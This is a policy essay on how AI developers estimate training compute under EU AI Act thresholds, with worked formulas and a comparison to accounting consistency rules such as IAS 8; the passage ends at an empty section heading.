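# Accounting-style consistency rules for estimating AI training compute

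## Why developers report training compute and what the rules leave to them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Several recent laws use training compute to determine which models carry extra legal duties. Regulators cannot measure it directly, so developers estimate it themselves, largely by methods they choose, and they know beforehand which estimates would bring them fewer duties.

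Company accounts pose the same difficulty. A firm can often value the same asset in more than one permitted way, and its managers usually prefer one profit figure over another. Accounting standard-setters therefore require the firm to keep to the method it has chosen and to explain any change. Consistency rules for training compute would require something similar of AI developers. How much such rules could achieve depends on how much freedom developers have now. The EU's rules go into some detail about estimation but still leave developers a good deal of freedom.

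### Why legislators count operations

A law aimed at the most capable models needs a test that works before anyone has seen what a given model can do. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release. The Act uses training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use because they have to reserve the chips before a large training run can start. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute is convenient because it combines the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data into a single quantity that developers can estimate fairly easily.

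Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. One of the Commission's worked examples uses the H100, a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At half that speed, one H100 would take about 640 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would take a little over three weeks.

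California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's definition counts both integer and floating-point operations, and it adds the compute used for later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to that of the original run. It does not specify how to estimate the total.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, warned that the EU's compute threshold may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as developers get more out of smaller specialised models and out of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy. More accurate accounting would not meet this objection, because the law can misjudge a model's risk even when the developer measures its compute perfectly. But the Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold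 at 10^25, so the count still decides which models the law presumes to be risky.

### What a developer has to report, and when

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the EU threshold or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters more in practice. Because planning comes before training, the Commission expects developers to estimate cumulative compute before they begin the large pre-training run, the first stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25, they notify the Commission. If it is below, they keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and throughout the model's later life, in case the total exceeds the threshold.

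The notification should give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the developer made it, including any approximations. A developer who fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, only gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

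An estimate below the threshold triggers no notification. The developer puts the figure in the model's technical documentation, which Annex XI of the Act requires to include the computational resources used and the training time, but hands the documentation over only if the AI Office asks for it. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to draw it up at all. This is a little perverse, because a developer that estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP may never have to show officials its figure, even though its choice of method may have kept it below the threshold, while one that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP reports the figure and explains how it got there.

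Developers send their notifications through EU SEND, a platform that keeps the contents confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish their compute figures. A rival or researcher who wanted to compare two developers' estimates would therefore have to rely on whatever the developers chose to release.

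### Two methods and a 30% margin

The annex to the guidelines describes two ways of estimating training compute. The hardware-based method starts from the chips and multiplies their number (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and their utilisation (U), the share of that peak speed which they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

The architecture-based method starts from the model's design and data, and for a common type of language model it comes down to about six operations for each parameter (P) and each training token (D), a token being a word or a piece of a word:

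C ≈ 6 × P × D

In one of the Commission's examples, the second formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The two methods can give noticeably different totals for the same model.

Paragraphs 123 to 125 of the July 2025 text allow a developer to choose any method for estimating training compute, and the two in the annex are only suggestions. The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's "best judgement", to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer should document its assumptions, method and uncertainties. The one firm rule about the arithmetic is that all operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so training with lower-precision number formats does not reduce the count.

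The 30% margin is wider than it may look, because the highest acceptable figure is nearly twice the lowest. If the reported figure is R, the true amount may lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R. A developer whose true compute is T may therefore report anything from T/1.3 to T/0.7, or about 77% to 143% of the true amount. A model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported as 9.3 × 10^24 or as 1.7 × 10^25. Asking for two significant figures as well makes little sense with a margin this wide.

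The Commission grants the margin because precise estimates are hard to make, particularly before training has finished. The margin does not change the threshold, since the presumption in Article 51 attaches to the computation actually used. A developer who knows that its model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has crossed the threshold, even if it could defend a lower estimate. A developer who does not know may have several respectable ways to estimate the figure. If one gives 9.3 × 10^24 and another 1.2 × 10^25, the three paragraphs provide no rule for choosing between them. They also do not require the developer to check its estimate with a second method, or to use the same method for its next model. An official who suspected that the developer had chosen a method for its convenient result would have to show that the estimate did not reflect the developer's best judgement, which depends partly on what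 people at the company thought at the time.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and has promised to review them when experience or technology makes that necessary. In May 2026, the Commission's download page for the guidelines still had the version of 18 July 2025.

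### Three kinds of discretion

A developer makes three kinds of decisions when estimating training compute, whether it wants a lower figure or just needs to produce one. These decisions are easy to confuse, and a rule that controls one kind may not affect the others.

The counting boundary determines which activities count toward the total. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For example, a developer that generates 100 pieces of private synthetic data and keeps the best ten for training should count the compute used to generate all 100. The total excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which the new one was distilled. The Commission concedes that a complete list is not feasible, so developers will always have to decide for themselves whether some activities count.

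The method is how a developer turns a given set of activities into a compute figure, whether from chips and hours, parameters and tokens, or something else. Paragraph 123 explicitly lets developers choose the method.

Even after the boundary and the method are fixed, the estimate can vary with the choice of inputs, the values that go into the method. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer of "Model H", a language model with a billion parameters, published a figure of 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated the total at about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 35% would have given 4.6 × 10^23 for the same training run. Both estimates are far below the 10^25 threshold, but for a model near the threshold, an equal change in assumed utilisation could move the estimate from one side to the other.

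### Who gains from a low figure, and who from a high one

Developers near a threshold have an incentive to keep their estimates below it. A developer whose estimate stays under 10^25 FLOP avoids the notification requirement, the presumption of systemic risk and the extra duties that follow, unless the Commission designates the model on other grounds. Open-source developers have more at stake, because a model with systemic risk also loses the exemption from technical documentation. The Commission also uses a lower threshold, treating 10^23 FLOP, combined with an ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose".

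Developers can still benefit from a low compute figure when it exceeds the threshold. Those who notify the Commission may argue that their model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts from a better position than one at 4 × 10^25. A low compute figure can also lower the reported energy consumption, since Annex XI lets developers who do not know a model's energy consumption base it on the compute used.

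Developers sometimes have reason to prefer a high figure, most clearly when other companies modify their models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose a company uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt a model. It exceeds the threshold if the original developer put its own compute at 6 × 10^24 FLOP (a third is 2 × 10^24), but not if the developer put it at 9 × 10^24 (a third is 3 × 10^24). Both figures for the original are below 10^25, so the higher one helps the developer's customers without adding to the developer's own obligations. A developer may also want a large number for publicity, or may prefer to notify when in doubt rather than risk a fine.

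A developer may prefer a low estimate for one model and a high estimate for the next, so its preferred estimation method can change too. A rule that guarded only against low estimates would miss the case of the modified model, where the developer may prefer a high one. None of this is evidence that any developer has skewed a figure.

### From calls for a standard to three candidate rules

Article 53(5) of the Act empowers the Commission to set out "measurement and calculation methodologies" through delegated acts, which are binding rules that fill in the detail of a law. The stated aim is "comparable and verifiable" documentation, particularly in the entries on compute and energy. The Commission could use this power to prescribe a method in place of the free choice in paragraph 123, or to set rules for how developers handle that choice.

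The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act under Article 53(5). Its online edition of Article 53, consolidated to 27 July 2026, lists the guidelines as a resource but no delegated act. Formal technical standards are another possible route, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models. The power in Article 53(5) also concerns the technical documentation, while the threshold is in a different article. The wording does not make clear whether a method prescribed for the documentation would also govern the threshold, although a developer would struggle to defend two different totals for the same model.

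The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has called for a standard way of accounting for compute. Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in 2025 that ambiguities in how compute is counted could create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds, and they proposed principles for an accounting standard that would be harder to game. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the hardware-based method with the architecture-based one (which it calls parameter-based) and also notes the need for standardised methods.

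The simplest rule would be a single compulsory method, but it would have to suit every kind of model and chip, and the Commission has so far preferred not to choose one. Three less restrictive rules would leave developers some choice but limit what they can gain from it. A declared-method rule requires a developer to name its estimation method in advance and use it for all its models and reports. A full-disclosure rule requires it to hand over the inputs behind each estimate so that someone else can redo the calculation. A highest-of rule requires it to run several specified methods and report the largest result.

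No published proposal appears to combine the three. The package here draws on separate proposals, and its parts can conflict. Under a highest-of rule, a developer may find that chip-hours give the larger total for one model, while parameters and tokens give the larger total for the next. Its headline figures would then rest on different methods, which a declared-method rule is meant to prevent.

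## How the choice of method changes the reported figure

The hardware-based and architecture-based formulas would give nearly the same total if a developer knew every input exactly. In practice, the inputs are less precise, because some depend on which records the developer consults, and utilisation depends on what the developer counts as useful work. The two totals can therefore be identical or differ by a factor of ten.

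### Chips, hours and peak speed

The hardware formula, C = N × L × H × U, starts with the number of chips and the time they ran, which developers usually record together as chip-hours. An H100 running at its peak rate performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a million chip-hours at 40% utilisation come to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers have to decide which chip-hours to include, even though chip-hours seem the most reliable input because somebody has to pay for them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, reports roughly 2 million chip-hours for the logged training segments and an allocation of 9 million for the whole project. The smaller figure excludes post-training (later stages that refine the model's behaviour), evaluation, trial runs and idle time. The European Commission's guidelines count post-training but do not require developers to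 count evaluation or exploratory research. The correct total under these guidelines is therefore between 2 and 9 million, and calculating it would require the job logs.

A chip's peak speed comes from its datasheet but depends on the number format. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 1,978 trillion in 8-bit ones. A developer that trained in 8-bit numbers but multiplied by the 16-bit peak would halve its estimate. The error cancels out if the developer also measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak.

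Runs that mix formats have no single peak. Pedersen and colleagues average the peaks, weighting each by the operations done in that format. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using the peak of the smallest format when work in several formats shares the same chips. They accept that this may overstate the total.

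### Utilisation

Utilisation is by far the least certain of the four inputs. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, so a developer that knew the other three exactly could still be off by a factor of three. The research group Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs in *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models. It prefers to count operations from the model's design where it can, because hardware estimates usually require an assumption about utilisation.

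Some developers have to assume a utilisation rate even for their own runs. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training with synthetic data, reports that producing its final dataset took 6,144.6 chip-hours. It multiplies this by an assumed utilisation of 20%, because the team had not tracked utilisation for every job. With the Commission's 50%, the estimate would have been two and a half times as high.

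Measured utilisation also depends on which periods are averaged. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% while pre-training ran steadily, but 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. Applying the 21% figure to all the chip-hours would overstate the run's compute by about a sixth.

### Parameters and tokens

The architecture formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, comes from counting about six operations per parameter for each token. To predict a token, a model multiplies its input by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more.

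P is the full parameter count only in a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so the developer should count only the active parameters. Frozen parameters, which training leaves unchanged, require about four operations instead of six, according to Erben and colleagues. D includes repeated tokens. The developer of "Model G", another of the Commission's examples, went through its 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

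The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the simple formula for most purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises in its *Issue Brief* that approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5%. The difference here is slightly over that limit.

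Omitting attention could cause a serious undercount for long texts. The operation count for one layer in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) implies that attention increases the rest of the work by a fraction of about s/6h, where s is the length of the text in tokens and h is the layer's width. With h = 16,384, a text of 8,192 tokens adds about 8%, and a text of 131,072 tokens more than doubles the work. The Commission limits the simple formula to "large" models, defined as those whose parameters significantly outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in the context. A billion-parameter model would pass this test even with a context of a billion tokens, so the test excludes almost no models.

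The Frontier Model Forum accepts both methods but calls counting from the architecture more precise and often preferable. This is fair when the formula matches the model the developer trained. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found a counter-example in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. The team training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model had compressed the data to a quarter of its width before passing it to the experts. The program's counter calculated with the full width and overstated the operations about threefold.

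### When the two formulas are one

The utilisation that developers publish is usually "model FLOP utilisation". It is the number of operations that the model's design requires, divided by the number the chips could have performed in the same time at peak speed. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B define it in this way. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the numerator is explicitly six operations per active parameter per token. In symbols:

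U = (6 × P × D) / (N × L × H)

If the developer then puts this U into the hardware formula, the chips, hours and peak speed all cancel:

C = N × L × H × U = 6 × P × D

The developer's second figure is the first estimate written out in more detail, so the two totals will match exactly even if the developer has miscounted the tokens or the software has counted a layer three times.

Erben and colleagues propose comparing the two methods to catch errors and undercounting. This works only if the utilisation figure is obtained independently of the model's design. Pedersen and colleagues took theirs from counters on the chips, which record how much of the time the matrix-multiplication units are busy, and adjusted it for clock speed. This let them catch an error in Megatron-LM, which had reported 54% utilisation for a job in which the counters showed 26%. Correcting the error lowered Megatron-LM's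 figure to 18%.

Across 608 training jobs, the two measures had almost identical averages, at 25.1% from the programs and 25.0% from the chips. For individual jobs, they differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the typical value. The correlation between them was 0.53, rising to 0.78 when 82 jobs with faulty operation counts were excluded. The chip counters therefore provide a check, but the two measures can differ substantially for a single model.

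The figures differ partly because hardware counters include repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* therefore separates "model FLOPs", the operations the model's design requires, from "hardware FLOPs", which also include the repeated work. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the hardware count by a third, from six operations per parameter and token to eight. The paper's technique repeats only part of the attention step, which keeps the two counts close. In one of the jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, utilisation was 26% according to the program's figure and 34% according to the chips' counters. Adding the recomputed operations raised the program's figure to 33%.

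The Commission says that developers need not count recomputation. But its hardware formula uses the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" achieved, without saying which operations to include. Suppose two developers carry out identical runs and recompute everything. If one takes utilisation from the chips' counters and the other from the model's design, the first reports a total a third higher. Both have followed the formula, and both are within the 30% margin because the lower total is 75% of the higher one.

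The choice of which computation to count can also affect an estimate through the utilisation figure. *Innata-0* (2026) analyses a run that trained a video model while a second, frozen network encoded the video. Utilisation was 25.28% counting only the trained network and 31.04% counting both. A developer that reported only the percentage would not reveal whether it had counted the frozen network's computation.

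### How far apart the methods are in practice

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In an older comparison, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI found no gap above a factor of 1.7 among a few models and advised doing both calculations as a sanity check.

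The JRC study gives the size of the average gap but not which method tends to produce the higher figure. A footnote refers only to a "lower estimate" and a "higher estimate". Erben and colleagues expect hardware estimates to be an upper bound, because chips also perform work that the architecture formula leaves out. This is reasonable when a developer has complete logs and measured utilisation, but if hours are missing or the guess at utilisation is too low, the hardware figure can easily be the lower one.

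Their data also fit a straight line well, with an R² of 0.897 (1 would be a perfect fit). But a line can fit well across models of very different sizes and still be far off for an individual model, so we can infer little from the fit about models near a threshold.

For an average pair of estimates, which differ by a factor of 1.4, the 30% margin would allow overstating compute but not understating it. If the developer reports the lower figure and the higher one is true, the error is 40% of the reported figure, which exceeds the margin. If it reports the higher figure and the lower one is true, the error is 29%, which is just within the margin. Many pairs will be closer than average, and for those both errors are within the margin.

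The first generation of Apertus models shows what this can mean near the EU threshold. *Apertus* (2025) puts the 70-billion-parameter model at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, close to the 6.3 × 10^24 that the simple architecture formula gives. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours. With the H100's peak speed for its Hopper chips and the Commission's 50% utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

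6,000,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

The higher figure is over the threshold. The lower figure is almost certainly more accurate, because it implies an ordinary utilisation of about 32% and the team had detailed records of its own throughput. But an outsider with only the chip-hours and the Commission's assumption would have concluded that the model carried a presumption of systemic risk, as would anyone who assumed a utilisation above 47%.

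### The Commission's Model H

The Commission's annex seems to contain a much larger gap. To justify treating 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, the Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models. It used the architecture formula for six of them and the hardware formula for the other two. One of those two was the billion-parameter Model H, whose 370,000 H100-hours came to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the assumed 50% utilisation.

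Model H appears to be Llama 3.2 1B. This is an inference, since the Commission does not name the model, but the details match closely. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, also gives 370,000 hours on the same type of H100, for a language model with 1.23 billion parameters. Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the architecture formula gives:

6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

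*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists the model at 5.4 × 10^22, having rounded the parameters down to one billion.

If the identification is right, the Commission's figure is about ten times what the architecture formula gives. Model H ranks first of the eight models in compute under the hardware formula and last under the architecture formula. The two results also fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 threshold that the example was meant to support.

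The assumed utilisation cannot easily explain the whole gap. At 20%, the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues give, the hardware estimate would still be 2.6 × 10^23, about four times the architecture figure. The two estimates match only at a utilisation of about 5%. Meta may have run the chips that inefficiently, but it would be surprising.

Pruning may explain some of the rest. Meta made the model by removing parts of a larger network and training what remained to recover the lost performance. If some of the 370,000 hours were spent training the network before pruning, when it had more than 1.23 billion parameters, a formula that uses the final size underestimates the compute.

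Meta also used distillation, training the small model to match the outputs of two larger ones, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The architecture formula does not count the compute used to produce those outputs. Meta lists 86,000 chip-hours for that separately, so the 370,000 hours probably don't include it. Handling the outputs during training could still have slowed the run and lowered utilisation, but Meta has not published the measurements that would show whether it did.

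The choice of which compute to count could matter more than any of these. For the cumulative total, the Commission wants developers to include the compute used to train any existing weights they build on. Using the same simple formula, *UberWeb* estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If Meta pruned the small model from one that size, training the parent took more compute than either estimate for Model H.

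### What happens when a developer picks the lower figure

A developer who chooses between two honest estimates can end up reporting a misleading figure. Suppose the developer has two estimates of the true compute T, and the logarithm of each equals ln T plus an error, a for one method and b for the other. (Logarithms suit the problem because the inputs multiply, so a 20% error in chip-hours becomes a 20% error in the total.) Assume both errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, correlation ρ and mean zero, so each method is right on average on the log scale.

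A developer that always reports the lower figure has an error equal to the smaller of a and b, which is:

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

On average (a + b)/2 is zero, which leaves half the average distance between the errors. The difference a − b is itself normal, with a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected error in the reported logarithm is therefore:

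E[min(a, b)] = −½ × σ√(2(1 − ρ)) × √(2/π) = −σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

With σ = 0.3 and unrelated errors (ρ = 0), this comes to −0.17, so the typical report is about 16% below the true amount. These values also imply that the two methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4, in line with the average that Erben and colleagues found. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both estimates rely on the same training logs, the shortfall drops to about 11%. In the circular case (ρ = 1), the two formulas always give the same answer, so the shortfall disappears, but comparing them is no longer a useful check.

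Near a threshold, a 16% shortfall matters more than its size relative to a 30% margin suggests. Suppose a model's true compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, again with σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0. A developer committed to one method has a 27% chance of getting an estimate below 10^25 FLOP, but the chance rises to 47% if the developer can report the lower of two estimates. With a third independent estimate to choose from, which the guidelines would also allow, the typical shortfall grows to about 22%.

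These numbers assume that neither method is biased, but real methods may be. For example, a utilisation figure that includes recomputation raises the hardware estimate, while incomplete logs lower it. The formula isolates the effect of choosing between the two estimates, which arises even if both calculations are honest. A developer that wanted a high figure and picked the larger estimate would overstate its compute to the same degree that picking the smaller one would understate it.

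### Three models near the threshold

In an invented example, a developer trains three models, A, B and C, one after another, and estimates the compute of each by both methods. All amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 1.

| Model | Hardware-based estimate | Architecture-based estimate | Reported under free choice | Distance from reported figure to the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
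| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 19% |
| B | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 29% |
| C | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 28% |

The developer prefers low figures and can choose a different method for each model, so it reports 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. None of the models crosses the threshold, although B and C each have an estimate above it. The 30% margin gives an official no grounds to object, because each reported figure would fall within it even if the model's higher estimate were exactly right.

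A developer required to use its "best judgement" still cannot report a figure it does not believe. If its engineers know that the logs for B are missing a month of training, they cannot honestly offer 0.85 as their estimate. In the example, the developer has no strong reason to trust one method over the other and chooses between them by looking at the results.

The three totals rise by 0.05 each time, as they might if the developer were gradually scaling up. A reader who saw only these totals could not tell that the developer had switched from the architecture formula to the hardware formula and back.

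## What financial reporting standards require when a method or an estimate changes

Companies that choose between permitted accounting methods face the same temptation as the developer of models A, B and C. Standard-setters have mostly let companies choose but regulated changes to that choice. A company that wants to change its method needs a good reason and usually has to recalculate its earlier figures. Revising an estimate is much easier, so it matters whether a change counts as a new method or a revised estimate.

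### Why companies have a choice at all

Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $10, later buys an identical one for $14, and then sells one of them for $20. Under the first-in, first-out method (FIFO), the shop treats the older lamp as sold, so it reports a profit of $10 and has a $14 lamp left in stock. Under last-in, first-out (LIFO), it treats the newer lamp as sold, so it reports a profit of $6 and has a $10 lamp left. If it averages the two costs, its profit is $8.

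All three answers are defensible. LIFO sets the sale against the most recent cost, while FIFO values the remaining lamp at close to what a replacement would cost. US rules allow all three methods, and international rules allow all but LIFO. The difference also disappears in time, because once the shop sells the second lamp for $20, its total profit is $16 under every method. (A compute estimate that is too low has no second sale to correct it.)

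### Policies, estimates and errors

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the standards that listed companies follow in the EU and many other places. Its rules on changing methods are in *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8).

Many accountants still know IAS 8 by its old title, *Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*. In April 2024 the IASB issued IFRS 18, a standard on how companies present their accounts, and moved some general requirements from an older standard into IAS 8. It retitled IAS 8 to reflect the move, according to its notes to *IAS 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*. IFRS 18 applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027, though companies may use it earlier, according to FM magazine's *New IFRS standard aims to improve corporate reporting*. The European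 Commission adopted it for EU companies in 2026. The requirements for changing policies and estimates are the same under both titles.

An accounting policy is a principle, basis, convention, rule or practice that a company applies in preparing its accounts. An accounting estimate is an amount of money that the company can't observe directly and has to work out using a technique and inputs. For example, a company that owns an office building as an investment may value it at its purchase price or at what it would sell for today, and that choice is a policy. If the company chooses today's value, it has to estimate that value, because nobody has just bought the building. It might use a technique that converts expected rents into a price, with the rents and an interest rate as inputs. Under paragraph 34A, changing the technique or an input is normally a change of estimate. Moving from the purchase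 price to today's value is a change of policy, because it changes the basis of measurement.

An error, unlike a change in method or estimate, comes from ignoring or misusing reliable information that the company had, or should have obtained, when it approved the accounts. If a company expects a customer to pay a $50 bill and the customer unexpectedly goes bankrupt the following year, the company revises its estimate. But if the company already had the bankruptcy notice when it approved the accounts, the original figure was an error.

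| | When it happens | Earlier figures | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of policy | A standard requires it, or the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information | Recalculated as far back as practicable | The change, the reasons for it, and the amount for each affected line |
| Change of estimate | Circumstances change, or the company learns more | Left alone | The change and its amount |
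| Correction of a material error | The company discovers the error | Corrected as far back as practicable | The error and the amount of the correction |

### What it takes to change a policy

Paragraph 13 of IAS 8 requires a company to apply its policies consistently to similar items. If another standard allows different policies for different categories, such as classes of property and equipment, the company must be consistent within each category. Paragraph 14 permits a company to change a policy only on the two grounds listed in the table. The reason, given in paragraph 15, is that readers need to compare a company's accounts over time to see trends.

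Under paragraph 16, a company isn't changing its policy if it applies a different one to transactions that differ in substance from earlier ones, or that are new or were previously immaterial (too minor to affect readers' decisions). A company could easily use this exception to avoid the rules on policy changes, since it can usually find something unusual about its latest transaction. US rules contain a similar exception. *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2025), a handbook from the accountancy firm KPMG, reports that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, have warned that the difference must be clear. In KPMG's example, a company buys a group of manufacturing assets in year 3 and a group of real estate assets in year 5, and the change of industry does not by itself justify a new policy.

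A company that voluntarily changes an accounting policy must recalculate the earlier years in its accounts as if it had always used the new one. Accountants call this retrospective application and reserve "restatement" for correcting errors, although in ordinary use "restatement" covers both. *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005), from the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), gives the example of a company called ABC that values its inventory by the last-in, first-out (LIFO) method for two years and switches to first-in, first-out (FIFO) at the start of the third.

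| Year | Net profit under LIFO | Net profit under FIFO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $648 | $636 |
| 2 | $540 | $576 |
| 3 | $470 | $482 |

ABC originally reported a profit of $540 for year 2. If it had kept that figure and reported $482 for year 3, its profit would have seemed to fall by 11%, but it fell by 16% from the recalculated year 2 figure of $576. (About $4 of the fall is the after-tax cost of an extra profit-sharing payment that ABC made because of the change.) Switching without recalculating would have hidden part of the fall. FIFO would have given a lower profit than LIFO in year 1 and a higher one afterwards, so ABC might well have wanted to start with LIFO and switch later.

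Before the FASB's 2005 standard, US companies included the cumulative effect of most voluntary changes in accounting method in their profit for the year of the change, so that profit could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the year's trading. In 2003, the IASB removed an option to use a similar treatment. Some of those it consulted wanted to keep the option, arguing that readers would notice an effect included in current profit. The IASB replied that disclosure would make the effect prominent enough.

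Paragraph 29 requires the company to describe the change, explain why the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information, and show the adjustment to each affected line for the current year and every earlier year it presents. Under paragraph 6D, however, a company cannot rectify an inappropriate policy by disclosing it or adding explanatory notes.

### When a company cannot recalculate

A company may stop recalculating once going further back becomes "impracticable". This means that it cannot do the work after making every reasonable effort, would have to guess what its managers intended at the time, or cannot separate what it could have known then from what it learned later. IAS 8 prohibits hindsight in these calculations. For example, a company that corrects an old estimate of its sick-leave costs must ignore a severe flu season that came afterward.

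The IASB had proposed an easier test, which would have excused companies from "undue cost or effort". It dropped the proposal because it thought managers' assessments would be too subjective for companies to apply the test consistently, and that weighing costs against benefits was its own job when it set the rules. The FASB received requests for the same exemption and likewise settled on "every reasonable effort".

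If a company lacks the records to apply a new method to all earlier years, it applies the method from the earliest date it can. The FASB gives the example of a company that moves from FIFO to LIFO but has complete records for only the previous three years. It keeps the old FIFO value of its inventory as the starting balance and applies LIFO from there. The result isn't fully consistent, but readers can compare the current year with the three before it.

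### Changing an estimate is easier

Under paragraph 34, a company may need to revise an estimate because circumstances have changed, or because it has new information or more experience. It applies the revision from that point on and does not restate earlier years. If it now expects more customers to default, the whole effect goes into the current year's profit. If it now expects a machine to last eight years instead of ten, it spreads the effect over the current year and the rest of the machine's life. Paragraph 39 requires the company to disclose the nature and amount of the change, including the effect on future years unless estimating that is impracticable.

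This is sensible when the estimate changed because of new evidence. The earlier figure was reasonable given what the company knew, and recalculating it would wrongly suggest that the company had made a mistake.

But a change of policy is often hard to distinguish from a change of estimate, and under paragraph 35 a company treats such doubtful cases as changes of estimate. It then doesn't have to show that the new approach gives more relevant information, or recalculate earlier figures. A company that wants to improve this year's profit therefore has an incentive to claim that it can't easily tell which kind of change it is making. (A developer that swapped one compute formula for another could face the same ambiguity.) Disclosing the amount of the change gives readers some protection, but they can't easily judge from the amount alone whether the company had a good reason for it.

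IAS 8 is much stricter about errors. Under paragraph 41, accounts fail to comply if they contain a material error, or an immaterial one that the company made intentionally "to achieve a particular presentation" of its results. For example, if a company is $2 short of its profit target and deliberately leaves out a $2 bill to reach the target, its accounts fail to comply even if the bill is trivial against its total costs.

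This rule applies only to errors, so it is less powerful than it first appears. A company can choose the more flattering of two permitted methods without making an error. An estimate towards the convenient end of a reasonable range isn't an error either, as long as the company hasn't ignored or misused the evidence.

### One change under both sets of rules

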